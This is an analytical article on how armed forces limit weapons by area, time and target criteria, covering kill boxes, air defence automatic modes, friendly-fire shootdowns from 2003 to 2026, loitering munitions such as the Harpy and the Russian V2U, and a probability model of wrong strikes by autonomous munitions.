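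In close air support, the ground commander keeps control of decisions that a kill box leaves to the crew. The U.S. Air Force describes controllers directing aircraft in real time towards the commander's highest-priority targets. If troops needed close support inside an established kill box, the Air Land Sea Application Center called for closing the affected part of the box. A crew that had been choosing its own targets there would then need a controller's permission to release weapons.

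Gunners firing artillery into a free-fire area usually receive coordinates and cannot see what is there. Someone else chose those coordinates, perhaps from a drone image or a patrol's report, and judged that the object there was a lawful target. If nobody is watching when the shells land, that judgement may be out of date. A truck seen at 2:00 may have left by 2:15, and a family may have stopped in its place. Unobserved fire into a purple kill box carries the same risk.

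People can still clear an autonomous weapon's search area and authorise the attack beforehand. They judge in advance which type of target the weapon should attack and whether the area and period are suitable. No person judges the particular object before the weapon strikes it, and Sari (2026) observes that most definitions of autonomous weapons are based on this absence of human intervention.

| Kind of attack | Coordination clearance | Target engagement authority | Judgement that this object is a lawful target worth attacking now |
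|---|---|---|---|
| Close air support | The ground commander's staff and the controller, for each attack | The ground commander, who usually acts through a trained controller | The ground commander and controller choose the target; the crew must confirm that it has found the right object and hold fire if in doubt |
| Air attack in a kill box | The commander who opened the box, in advance for the whole block and period | The joint force commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, in some cases the aircrew | The aircrew, sometimes relying on identification by others |
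| Unobserved artillery fire into a free-fire area | The commander with authority over the area, in advance | The joint force commander, or the subordinate commander with delegated authority who orders the fire | Whoever selects the target from earlier reports; the gunners cannot see it |
| Autonomous weapon in a search area | The commander responsible for the area, before activation | The joint force commander, or the subordinate with delegated authority who approves the weapon's use | No person judges the particular object; the weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile that people approved beforehand |

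## How do air defence engagement zones hand the firing decision to machines?

For decades armed forces have let machines fire at objects that no person has assessed, mostly in air defence. An incoming missile can leave a ship's crew less than a minute to respond, so the crew sets limits beforehand and lets a computer fire at anything that falls within them. Air defenders also divide the sky into areas, but these work differently from kill boxes.

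### Who fires in which zone

An engagement zone is a volume of airspace in which a given air defence weapon or fighter force is responsible for engaging targets. Surface-to-air missiles have this responsibility in a missile engagement zone, and fighter aircraft have it in a fighter engagement zone. Planners further divide missile engagement zones into high-altitude, low-altitude and short-range zones.

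In a joint engagement zone, missiles and fighters engage targets in the same airspace at the same time. This requires the most reliable identification, because missile crews must tell enemy aircraft from the friendly fighters flying among them. Where planners cannot count on such identification, they keep friendly aircraft out of the missile zone or route them through it at set heights and speeds.

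An engagement zone mainly settles who shoots, so that two units don't fire at the same aircraft or each leave it to the other. Unlike a kill box, which gives advance clearance to attack for a few hours, it gives nobody authority to fire and may stay in force for weeks. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*, the area air defence commander may delegate that authority to a control and reporting centre, a radar unit that directs the fighters and missile batteries in its sector. Where aircraft are hard to identify, this centre may be the lowest level that holds the authority to fire.

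The two kinds of area do appear together in the planning documents. The 2017 edition of *JP 3-01*, the Joint Chiefs' manual on air and missile threats, includes a template for an air defence plan. The template has an appendix for the kill box grid and separate entries for self-defence criteria and for weapons control status, which determines how sure a crew must be before it fires.

### Free, tight and hold

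Commanders set the weapons control status by giving one of three orders.

| Order | What the crew may fire at | What this means for an unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not positively identified as friendly | The crew may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has positively identified as hostile | The crew must hold fire until it knows more |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | The crew must hold fire unless the aircraft attacks or a superior orders the shot |

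Weapons free reverses the burden of proof that applies in a kill box, where a pilot needs positive grounds to call a column of trucks military. A missile crew under weapons free may fire at any aircraft it has not positively identified as friendly. That identification often comes from an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which a transponder on the aircraft answers a coded radio signal. An aircraft that does not answer may be an enemy, or it may be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or the wrong codes.

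Crews keep the right of self-defence under all three orders. This matters to crews of radar-guided weapons because enemies build anti-radiation missiles that home in on radar signals. If a display shows such a missile flying at the battery, the crew may fire even under weapons hold, so avoiding a mistaken shot depends on the display being right.

### Firing within preset limits

Air defence systems can usually run in several modes. In a semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks objects and recommends targets, and a person gives the command to fire. In an automatic mode, the computer fires at anything that falls within preset limits, while an operator watches and can stop it.

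Aegis, the US Navy's system for linking a ship's radar, computers and missiles, allows the crew to write these limits as a set of conditions. Suppose a warship expects low-flying cruise missiles from a coast to the east. Its crew might allow automatic fire at any object that is

- within 25 kilometres of the ship
- on a bearing between north-east and south-east
- below 100 metres
- faster than 200 metres per second
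- flying towards the ship
- giving no friendly IFF reply.

An airliner at 10,000 metres is above the height limit. A coastguard helicopter is too slow, and so is a friendly jet slowing to about 70 metres per second to land on a carrier. But a friendly jet flying home fast and low from the east with a dead transponder meets all six conditions, and the computer would treat it as a missile.

The limits on position define the area, and the system uses the other limits to identify targets, which a pilot does by looking at the trucks. People still decide what counts as a target, but they decide for a whole class of objects before any particular object appears. The operator can still veto an engagement, but this helps only if the operator discovers a mistake in time.

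Navies accept this because a ship has little time to react to a low-flying missile. The earth's curvature hides the missile from the ship's radar until it comes over the horizon. The distance to the missile at that point, in kilometres, is roughly 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that is about 28 kilometres. A missile would cover that distance in about 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 39 seconds at 700 metres per second.

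Close-in guns have much less time, because they are the last defence after missiles have failed. A gun that can hit targets at two kilometres has under seven seconds against the slower missile and under three against the faster one. Nobody can identify an object, decide and fire in three seconds. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied ships, therefore searches, tracks and fires by itself once the crew has put it in automatic mode. It checks whether an object is approaching, is moving at a speed within set limits and could hit the ship. It does not check for an IFF reply, so the crew's main protection against hitting a friendly aircraft is to control when the gun is on and who flies nearby.

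Crews of Patriot, the US Army's main long-range air defence missile, can also choose between automatic and semi-automatic fire. Automatic fire is easier to justify against ballistic missiles, whose speed and path seldom resemble those of an aircraft. But the computer distinguishes missiles from aircraft, and in 2003 it got this wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down the second of two British Tornado jets returning to their base in Kuwait. The jet was beginning its descent, at just under 18,000 feet, and its pilot and navigator were killed. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated an anti-radiation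 missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The computer had classified the Tornado by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

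The crew had few ways to check the classification. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's encrypted mode was working, but the Tornado's transponder was not, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

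FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode". In the British inquiry, autonomous operation means that the battery had little contact with its headquarters. The computer misclassified the aircraft, but the crew launched the missile.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

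The American and British investigators emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that US Central Command traced the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules among eight contributory factors. Five of the eight concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it. The board also found that the Tornado might have flown a different route home if the people who wrote the return procedures had considered the batteries' positions and range.

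The British explanation is more convincing. Transponders sometimes fail, so a force that treats a missing signal as a sign of hostility needs another way to recognise its own aircraft. A stricter weapons control order would probably not have helped, because the crew believed it was defending itself.

On 2 April 2003 another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile. The AI Incident Database, which lists the case alongside The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), summarises it as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. This summary is thin evidence about what the operators knew, because "approval" could mean an order to launch at a particular track, or only an order to ready the launchers while the system was set to fire by itself.

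### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. On 22 December 2024 it fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed a jet whose crew had just ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking the strike group that night.

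Identification failed first. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The people on watch did not know about the IFF fault, so they had no reason to think it explained the missing replies.

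Coordination was poor as well. The cruiser had sailed with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. Commanders then surprised the cruiser's captain by reassigning some of the strike aircraft to defend the group against drones and missiles. After the first missile, somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

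Software contributed to the error. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected Aegis ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting the system's faults. But the captain made the decision to fire, and the inquiry called that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short account, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough. By not mentioning the faulty equipment, it makes the error look more purely human than it was.

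Less is known about the other incidents of these years. In February 2024 the crew of a German warship misidentified an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea and fired at it. Ubiratã Online, a Brazilian news site, reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

On 2 March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean a missile battery. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relayed reports that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles while responding to Iranian drones, which CENTCOM had not confirmed. If those reports are right, the main failure was that a pilot misidentified the aircraft, and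 there is no evidence that automation played a part.

The latest case is an American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Central Command's preliminary finding is that another US aircraft targeted it incorrectly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). An American official confirmed that US forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire", but the new term does not specify whether identification or coordination failed, and the investigation is still under way.

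The public evidence does not show a machine firing by itself in any of these cases since 2024, so they are poor evidence about automatic modes. The Gettysburg case does resemble the Tornado case in one respect, because in both a person made the final decision on the basis of a false classification.

### Do operators still control the weapon?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that a person in this position may control very little. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), which they published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, catalogues automated and autonomous features in 28 air defence systems and examines failures involving four systems. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems of this general kind.

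They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. At the moment of firing, the machine works too fast and does too much for the operator to deliberate. Over the decades, armed forces have also handed one task after another to machines, moving the operator from active control to passive supervision. They describe the remaining role as "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have nothing to do for hours and then have to notice within seconds that the machine is wrong, using information that comes mostly from the machine.

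Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control, in addition to the power to abort an attack. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's classification instead of trusting it too much. The Patriot crew of March 2003 could have held fire, but it fell short on all three conditions. It had little training in false alarms, it lacked the wider air picture, and the Army had taught it to trust the system, so it had no good reason to think that it should hold fire.

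Their larger claim is that states, by using these systems for decades without much public scrutiny, have come to accept a reduced human role as normal, and that this undercuts the attempt to write meaningful human control into international law. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts later urged the British Parliament to acknowledge that weapons with such functions are already in widespread use.

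The evidence supports the claim about particular decisions better than the claim about the trend. A catalogue shows what machines can do, and a study of shootdowns shows how operators fail. Neither gives an error rate, because the sample leaves out the many engagements in which a system correctly stopped a missile. They also cannot show that crews with less automation would have made fewer mistakes.

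Defenders of automatic fire reply that the alternative is often to be hit. If a missile will arrive in forty seconds, requiring a person to examine each target may mean losing the ship and several hundred sailors. They add that the usual target is a missile or drone with nobody on board, and that few civilians are in the air over a naval battle. Bode and Watts accept that crews operate these systems within controlled limits and environments, but deny that this is enough.

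Speed is a strong reason to automate firing for a close-in gun, but a weaker one for a long-range battery, whose crew may have a minute or more and can sometimes learn something by waiting. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and would probably have seen that the object was not behaving like a missile if they had waited a little longer.

The argument about civilians depends on where the battery is located. Bode and Watts study three airliners shot down by air defences: Iran Air 655 over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 near Tehran in 2020. The three shootdowns killed 764 people. In the 1988 case, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook the climbing Airbus for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

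People launched the missiles in all three cases, so the losses are stronger evidence against assuming that the sky is clear of airliners than against automatic fire. A commander who relies on that assumption has to make it true by closing the airspace to airliners or by limiting fire to heights and speeds that rule them out. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects close to the waves nearly meets that requirement, but a missile battery beside an open air route does not, unless its crew can reliably tell an airliner from an attacker.

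## How are autonomous weapons confined to an area and a period?

A ship's close-in gun can hit only what comes within a few kilometres of the ship, and the crew can switch it off. A weapon that flies away from its launcher to search for a target lacks these limits, so someone has to decide before launch where it may search, for how long and for what, and there has to be a way to enforce those decisions.

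Suppose the land commander in Iraq has no fighters to send into the ten-mile square, so a unit launches a loitering munition, an expendable drone that carries a built-in warhead, circles over an area and dives into its target. The unit wants it to attack armoured vehicles inside the square between two o'clock and four, and nothing else.

### What keeps the weapon inside its limits

The unit enters the coordinates of the square's corners into the munition's navigation computer. In flight, the computer estimates its position, compares it with the corners and turns the munition back at the edge. This software limit is only as accurate as the position estimate. If jamming cuts off satellite navigation, the computer can fall back on inertial sensors, which track the munition's movements, but their small errors accumulate. If the error grew by a kilometre every ten minutes, after half an hour the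 munition could be circling up to three kilometres outside the square while its computer placed it inside.

The target's position matters as well as the munition's. A camera near the edge of the square can detect a truck two kilometres outside it. Unless the software locates the truck and rejects it as a target, the boundary limits where the munition flies but not what it hits.

Fuel or battery charge limits how long a munition can fly, but a kill box closes at a set time of day. If the box closes at four and a unit launches a munition with two hours' endurance at half past three, the munition could still attack at five. To prevent that, the unit needs a timer tied to the clock, or an order not to launch after two. A drone can also wait on the ground with its motors off for far longer than it can fly. In Ukraine, both sides land small drones beside roads and leave them in ambush.

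The target profile, in this case one for armoured vehicles, is also software. Someone must have decided how closely an object has to match it before the munition dives. A looser setting finds more camouflaged tanks but mistakes more tractors for tanks.

Recalling a munition requires a radio link, which may also let an operator move the search area or disarm the warhead. But hills can block the signal, an enemy can jam it, and some weapons have no link. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the munition does if it loses its link or can't tell where it is. It could continue its mission, fly to a holding point, return to base or come down with its warhead disarmed. Coming down disarmed usually protects people on the ground best, but it lets an enemy with a jammer defeat every munition within the jammer's range. A force that expects jamming therefore has a strong reason to choose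 a weapon that continues its mission.

Orders set the remaining limits, including the hours of launch, the choice of square and the duty to keep friendly troops out of it. They may also require an operator to approve each target, even if the weapon can strike without approval. A hurried unit can break such an order without altering the weapon. Physical limits are much harder to break, but they are usually far looser than a commander wants.

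### The Harpy

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries makes to destroy air defence radars, is the standard example of an autonomous weapon that searches an area. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, describe how it works. Before launch, the operator sets a loitering area by programming a flight route or satellite coordinates, and specifies the radio frequency bands of the radars to attack. The Harpy flies to the area and searches for signals in those bands. When it finds one, it can home in on the radar and destroy it without direct supervision. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy can break off its dive and return to its loitering pattern.

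According to the analyst Paul Scharre, whom Bode and Watts quote, the person who launches the Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and period, and the Harpy selects the particular radar. This division of the decision closely resembles that in a kill box. IAI advertises that a force can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location.

Only the Harpy's programmed route and position estimate keep it inside its area. It has enough fuel to fly for up to nine hours, which even at 100 kilometres an hour would take it 900 kilometres, far beyond a ten-mile square. Palladyne AI, which markets the weapon, states that it works without satellite navigation, but that does not establish how accurately it keeps to its area.

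The target profile is narrow because few objects transmit like an air defence radar, but it contains nothing about the radar's surroundings. The original Harpy has no camera, so nobody can see whether the radar is in a desert or beside a block of flats. The return to loitering is not a safeguard for civilians either, because it depends on the radar's signal and not on who is nearby. IAI developed a data link for remote target designation in the early 2000s, but without a camera the link still gives the operator little to judge by.

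IAI's later Harop carries a camera and a two-way link. Its operator can redirect it in flight, examine the target on video, authorise the attack and still abort it afterwards. The smaller Mini Harpy has both a radar seeker and a camera, and IAI sells it as both fully autonomous and "man in the loop". Outsiders cannot tell from such a weapon's hardware whether a person will approve the target.

IAI's sales brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) advertises the Harpy as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and claims it has had unmatched success in combat. Bode and Watts list China, India, South Korea and Turkey among the buyers, but found it unclear whether any force had used such a weapon in its autonomous mode.

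### Searching shells and fixed guns

A sensor-fused artillery shell has a much tighter boundary. The Franco-Swedish BONUS and the German SMArt 155 work in broadly the same way. A gun fires the shell at a place where someone has reported armoured vehicles. The shell releases two submunitions above that place, and they spin as they fall, sweeping the ground with their sensors. If a submunition's readings match the profile of an armoured vehicle, it fires a slug of metal down through the vehicle's roof. It is designed to destroy itself if it finds no target.

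Each BONUS submunition searches up to about 32,000 square metres, a circle roughly 100 metres in radius. The ten-nautical-mile square covers about 343 square kilometres, more than 10,000 times as much. The submunition falls at about 45 metres a second, so its search lasts only seconds. Gravity sets both limits, so jamming cannot extend them. But nobody can recall the shell after it is fired, and if the gun is badly aimed, the whole search area shifts.

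The design of a fixed sentry gun confines it to an area but not to a period. South Korean companies built two well-known models, the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II, to watch borders and bases. The gun can't leave its mount, its range limits how far it can shoot, and a mechanical stop can limit how far it turns. With power and ammunition, it could stay active for months, so only a timer or an order sets when it stops.

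The target criterion is also cruder than the Harpy's. A heat sensor can detect a person walking in a forbidden strip but cannot distinguish an infiltrator from a defector or a lost farmer, so fences, warning signs and patrols have to keep innocent people out. The makers of the Super aEgis II said in 2015 that their first version could fire automatically, but that an operator now had to enter a password before it could shoot because customers had asked for safeguards. Israel's guns along the Gaza fence also relied on remote operators to fire them. There is no good public evidence that any of these guns has shot a person without an operator's command.

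### How far and how long loitering munitions can search

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired. All appeared to have some automated navigation, and at least eight appeared to have target recognition software. Most makers said an operator had to approve each strike, and most of the weapons had some way to abort a strike. The catalogue relies on public material, much of it from the makers.

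The range and endurance figures below come from the study. The last column gives the largest area the weapon could reach from its launch point, calculated as a circle whose radius is the range.

| Loitering munition | Range | Endurance | Area within range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 (United States) | 10 km | 15 minutes | 314 sq km |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | 10 km | 30 minutes | 314 sq km |
| Drone40 (Australia) | 20 km | 60 minutes | 1,257 sq km |
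| Warmate (Poland) | 30 km | 60 minutes | 2,827 sq km |
| Lancet-3 (Russia) | 40 km | 40 minutes | 5,027 sq km |

In a shorter article for the Red Cross, Bode and Watts give the range of current anti-personnel loitering munitions as 5 to 50 kilometres and their endurance as 15 minutes to six hours. A circle with a 50-kilometre radius covers about 7,850 square kilometres, about three times the area of a half-degree grid cell in central Iraq. By Bode and Watts's count, 14 of the 24 weapons have anti-personnel target profiles and 18 are advertised for use in populated areas.

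Some argue that long range and endurance leave the operator uncertain about where and when force will fall. This is true of a weapon that selects its own target, but an operator who watches the video and approves each strike knows the place and time when deciding, however far the weapon has flown. Range and endurance figures also describe what the weapon can do, and a careful unit could programme a much smaller area. But a quoted range may reflect the reach of the radio link as much as the battery, so a force that stopped using the link might be able to send the same weapon further.

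### Which weapons select their own targets in current wars?

Reports of autonomous weapons often cover both weapons that select their own targets and weapons that follow a target a person has selected. Many drones in Ukraine are of the second kind. They lock on to a vehicle that an operator has picked and follow it through the last part of the flight, when jamming is worst. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* does not count such a weapon as autonomous, because a person selected the target.

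The first widely publicised claim that a machine had selected its own targets concerned fighting in Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that forces allied to the government had used the Kargu-2 and other weapons against retreating fighters in March 2020, and that the weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator. Bode and Watts point out that the panel did not state which mode the Kargu-2 was in or whether it killed anyone. Its maker, STM, denied that it could attack without an operator, but had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. The case is therefore better evidence that such a capability was claimed than that an autonomous strike took place.

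The Russian V2U is a stronger candidate. Ukraine's defence intelligence service said in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Russian forces were using it mainly around Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. According to Kohanets, in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, it navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. It carries only one satellite navigation module, which the intelligence service took as a sign that Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of jamming. United24 Media gives its range as up to 80 kilometres.

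The drone's stored photographs of terrain can serve as a boundary, since it can't use them to find its position over ground they don't show. Whether the boundary holds depends on what the drone does when it can no longer match the ground to a photograph, which is not public.

Most evidence about Russia's V2U drone comes from Ukrainian examination of captured units. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) qualifies its account with "if these reports are true". That same month, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. In September 2025, Ukrainian media reported that V2Us had injured people at a market. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) records those reports but gives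 no forensic evidence that the drones selected the market or the people in it.

In the best-documented case, on 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, reports that an operator is believed to have programmed the drone to fly to the station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks was to choose what to hit. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target.

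Investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. This shows that nobody was steering them, but the same would be true of a simple drone flying to fixed coordinates. The Nvidia minicomputer, which the Russians had not encrypted, provides stronger evidence of autonomous targeting. Ukrainian experts said it held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

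The case has gaps, since the experts and officials were Ukrainian and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones, not the one that killed the three civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and other news reports carried the same story, so they add little evidence. Still, the physical evidence makes autonomous target selection likely. If the account is right, the three civilians died inside an area that a person had chosen, even though it was as small as one petrol station.

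Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says the country is testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza had found no reports of deaths from them by August 2026. An earlier CSIS assessment, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own, but the tests suggest this is changing.

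These drones also look for different targets from the Harpy. Calibre Defence thinks a V2U could quite feasibly recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because little else looks like them, but notes that both armies rely heavily on civilian vehicles for transport. A target profile that included those vehicles would also match residents' cars.

### A "kill zone" is not a kill box

Reports from Ukraine often describe a "kill zone" along the front, a strip many kilometres deep in which drones are likely to find and attack anything that moves. Unlike a kill box, which has agreed boundaries and which a commander opens and closes at set times, a kill zone is just an area of danger. It is deeper where more drones are flying and shallower where jamming or bad weather keeps them away.

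A drone pilot who spots a van in the strip therefore needs the same authority and identification as anywhere else. A commander could open a kill box or launch an autonomous weapon inside the strip, but would have to set its limits separately. Even where anything that moves in the strip is likely to be hit, movement would be a poor target profile, because civilians remain in some of the villages and medics drive through.

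### How armed forces usually limit these weapons

The ICRC paper, first published in October 2025 and since updated, finds that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. These are military objectives by nature, rather than only because of their use or location. Most of the weapons operate where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who can intervene in real time.

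The paper gives no counts behind "most" and "almost all", so these are an informed organisation's impressions, not survey results. These descriptions fit ship guns and the systems that protect tanks from incoming rockets better than they fit the Harpy or a searching shell. The ICRC treats mines, which treaties regulate separately, as crude autonomous weapons that armed forces have used with far fewer restrictions. It also warns of a trend towards more kinds of target and place, including through loitering munitions. The Zaporizhzhia drone fits that trend because its target profile was a civilian type of object and its search area was a city.

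The table compares a kill box with autonomous weapons that search an area.

| Part | Kill box | Autonomous weapon | What enforces the weapon's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Coordinates and altitudes that staffs publish and crews follow | A programmed area for a loitering munition, a small patch of ground for a searching shell, the field of fire for a fixed gun | Software for the loitering munition; mainly physics for the shell and the gun |
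| Clock | Fixed opening and closing times, which the commander can change | Usually a duration that starts at launch; a fixed gun has no natural end | Fuel, battery or gravity at the outer limit; a timer or orders for anything shorter |
| Target criteria | Rules of engagement and priorities, which the crew applies to each object | A target profile that people choose before activation | Software, within the limits of the sensors |
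| Last look | The crew, before and during the attack | None for a searching shell or an original Harpy; possible where a weapon has a camera and a link | Orders, or software that blocks a strike without approval |
| Recall | A call by voice or data link; the crew can also break off on its own judgement | An abort command if the weapon has a working link; otherwise only the responses that designers built in | Software and the radio link; nothing can recall a shell in flight |

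## How does the risk of a wrong strike change with area and time?

A smaller box or a shorter flight lowers the chance of a wrong strike, because a weapon that searches less ground meets fewer civilian vehicles it could mistake for targets. It also meets fewer real targets. A simple model can show how much each limit helps, but its numbers are assumptions because there are no good public figures for the error rates of real autonomous weapons.

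### One weapon with one warhead

Suppose a loitering munition searches *S* square kilometres for armoured vehicles. It has one warhead, so its first strike ends the search. The result depends on four other numbers:

- *r*, the number of civilian lookalikes per square kilometre, such as tractors and lorries
- *p*, the chance that the weapon attacks a lookalike it meets
- *t*, the number of real targets per square kilometre
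- *q*, the chance that it attacks a real target it meets.

For each square kilometre searched, the weapon meets on average *pr* lookalikes that it would attack and *qt* targets that it would attack. If both kinds of vehicle lie scattered at random, the chance that it searches the whole area without striking anything is exp(−(*pr* + *qt*)*S*). If it does strike, the chance that the strike is wrong is *pr*/(*pr* + *qt*). Therefore:

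chance of a wrong strike = [*pr*/(*pr* + *qt*)] × [1 − exp(−(*pr* + *qt*)*S*)]

Suppose *p* is 0.01, *r* is 2, *q* is 0.8, *t* is 0.02 and *S* is 25. The weapon rejects 99 lookalikes in 100, but the area contains about 50 lookalikes and on average only half a target. Then *pr* is 0.02 and *qt* is 0.016, so 56% of strikes are wrong. The chance of any strike is 59%, and the chance of a wrong strike is about 33%.

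The table changes one thing at a time from this starting case.

| Case | Wrong strike | Right strike | No strike | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 33% | 26% | 41% | 56% |
| Half the area (*S* = 12.5) | 20% | 16% | 64% | 56% |
| Emptier ground (*r* = 0.05) | 1% | 33% | 66% | 3% |
| Stricter target profile (*p* = 0.001, *q* = 0.5) | 4% | 22% | 74% | 17% |
| A crew that rejects 90% of wrong selections and no right ones | 4% | 32% | 64% | 11% |

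The formula comes from work at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, the service's graduate school, on "wide area search munitions", small flying weapons that would find, classify and attack targets by themselves. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, credits David Jacques and Robert Leblanc with first setting out the theory in 1998. Until then, analysts had judged a munition mainly by the chance that a shot destroyed its target, which left out the difficulty of finding the target among other objects. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, gives the chance of a right strike. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, add the expression for a wrong strike, which is the formula above with different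 letters.

### What a smaller box achieves

Halving the area cuts the chance of a wrong strike from 33% to 20%, but it cuts the chance of a right strike in nearly the same proportion. The weapon strikes less often, but 56% of its strikes are still wrong. Changing the area alone cannot change that share, because the area does not appear in its formula, *pr*/(*pr* + *qt*).

A commander who still wants to search the other half could send a second weapon there. Each weapon would then have a 20% chance of a wrong strike, for an average of 0.40 wrong strikes in total, compared with 0.33 for one weapon searching the whole area. The total is higher because a single weapon's first strike ends its search before it reaches the remaining ground, whereas a strike by one of several weapons does not stop the others from searching their parts of the box.

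At the other extreme, a weapon that searched until it found something to strike would strike the wrong thing 56% of the time. In the starting case, it meets an average of one lookalike that it would attack in every 50 square kilometres. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) defines a similar threshold for searches of people, the population size at which the expected number of false alerts reaches about one. The ten-nautical-mile kill box in the earlier examples covers 343 square kilometres, nearly seven times this weapon's 50-square-kilometre threshold.

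Shrinking the search increases the share of strikes on the right target when the commander has a good idea of where the target is. Kish and colleagues model a single target whose exact position is unknown but is most likely close to a known point, with lookalikes spread evenly around it. The munition spirals outwards from that point to a radius of 5 units, ten times the standard deviation of the target's position. At the best fixed sensor setting, it attacks the target 61% of the time and a lookalike 39% of the time.

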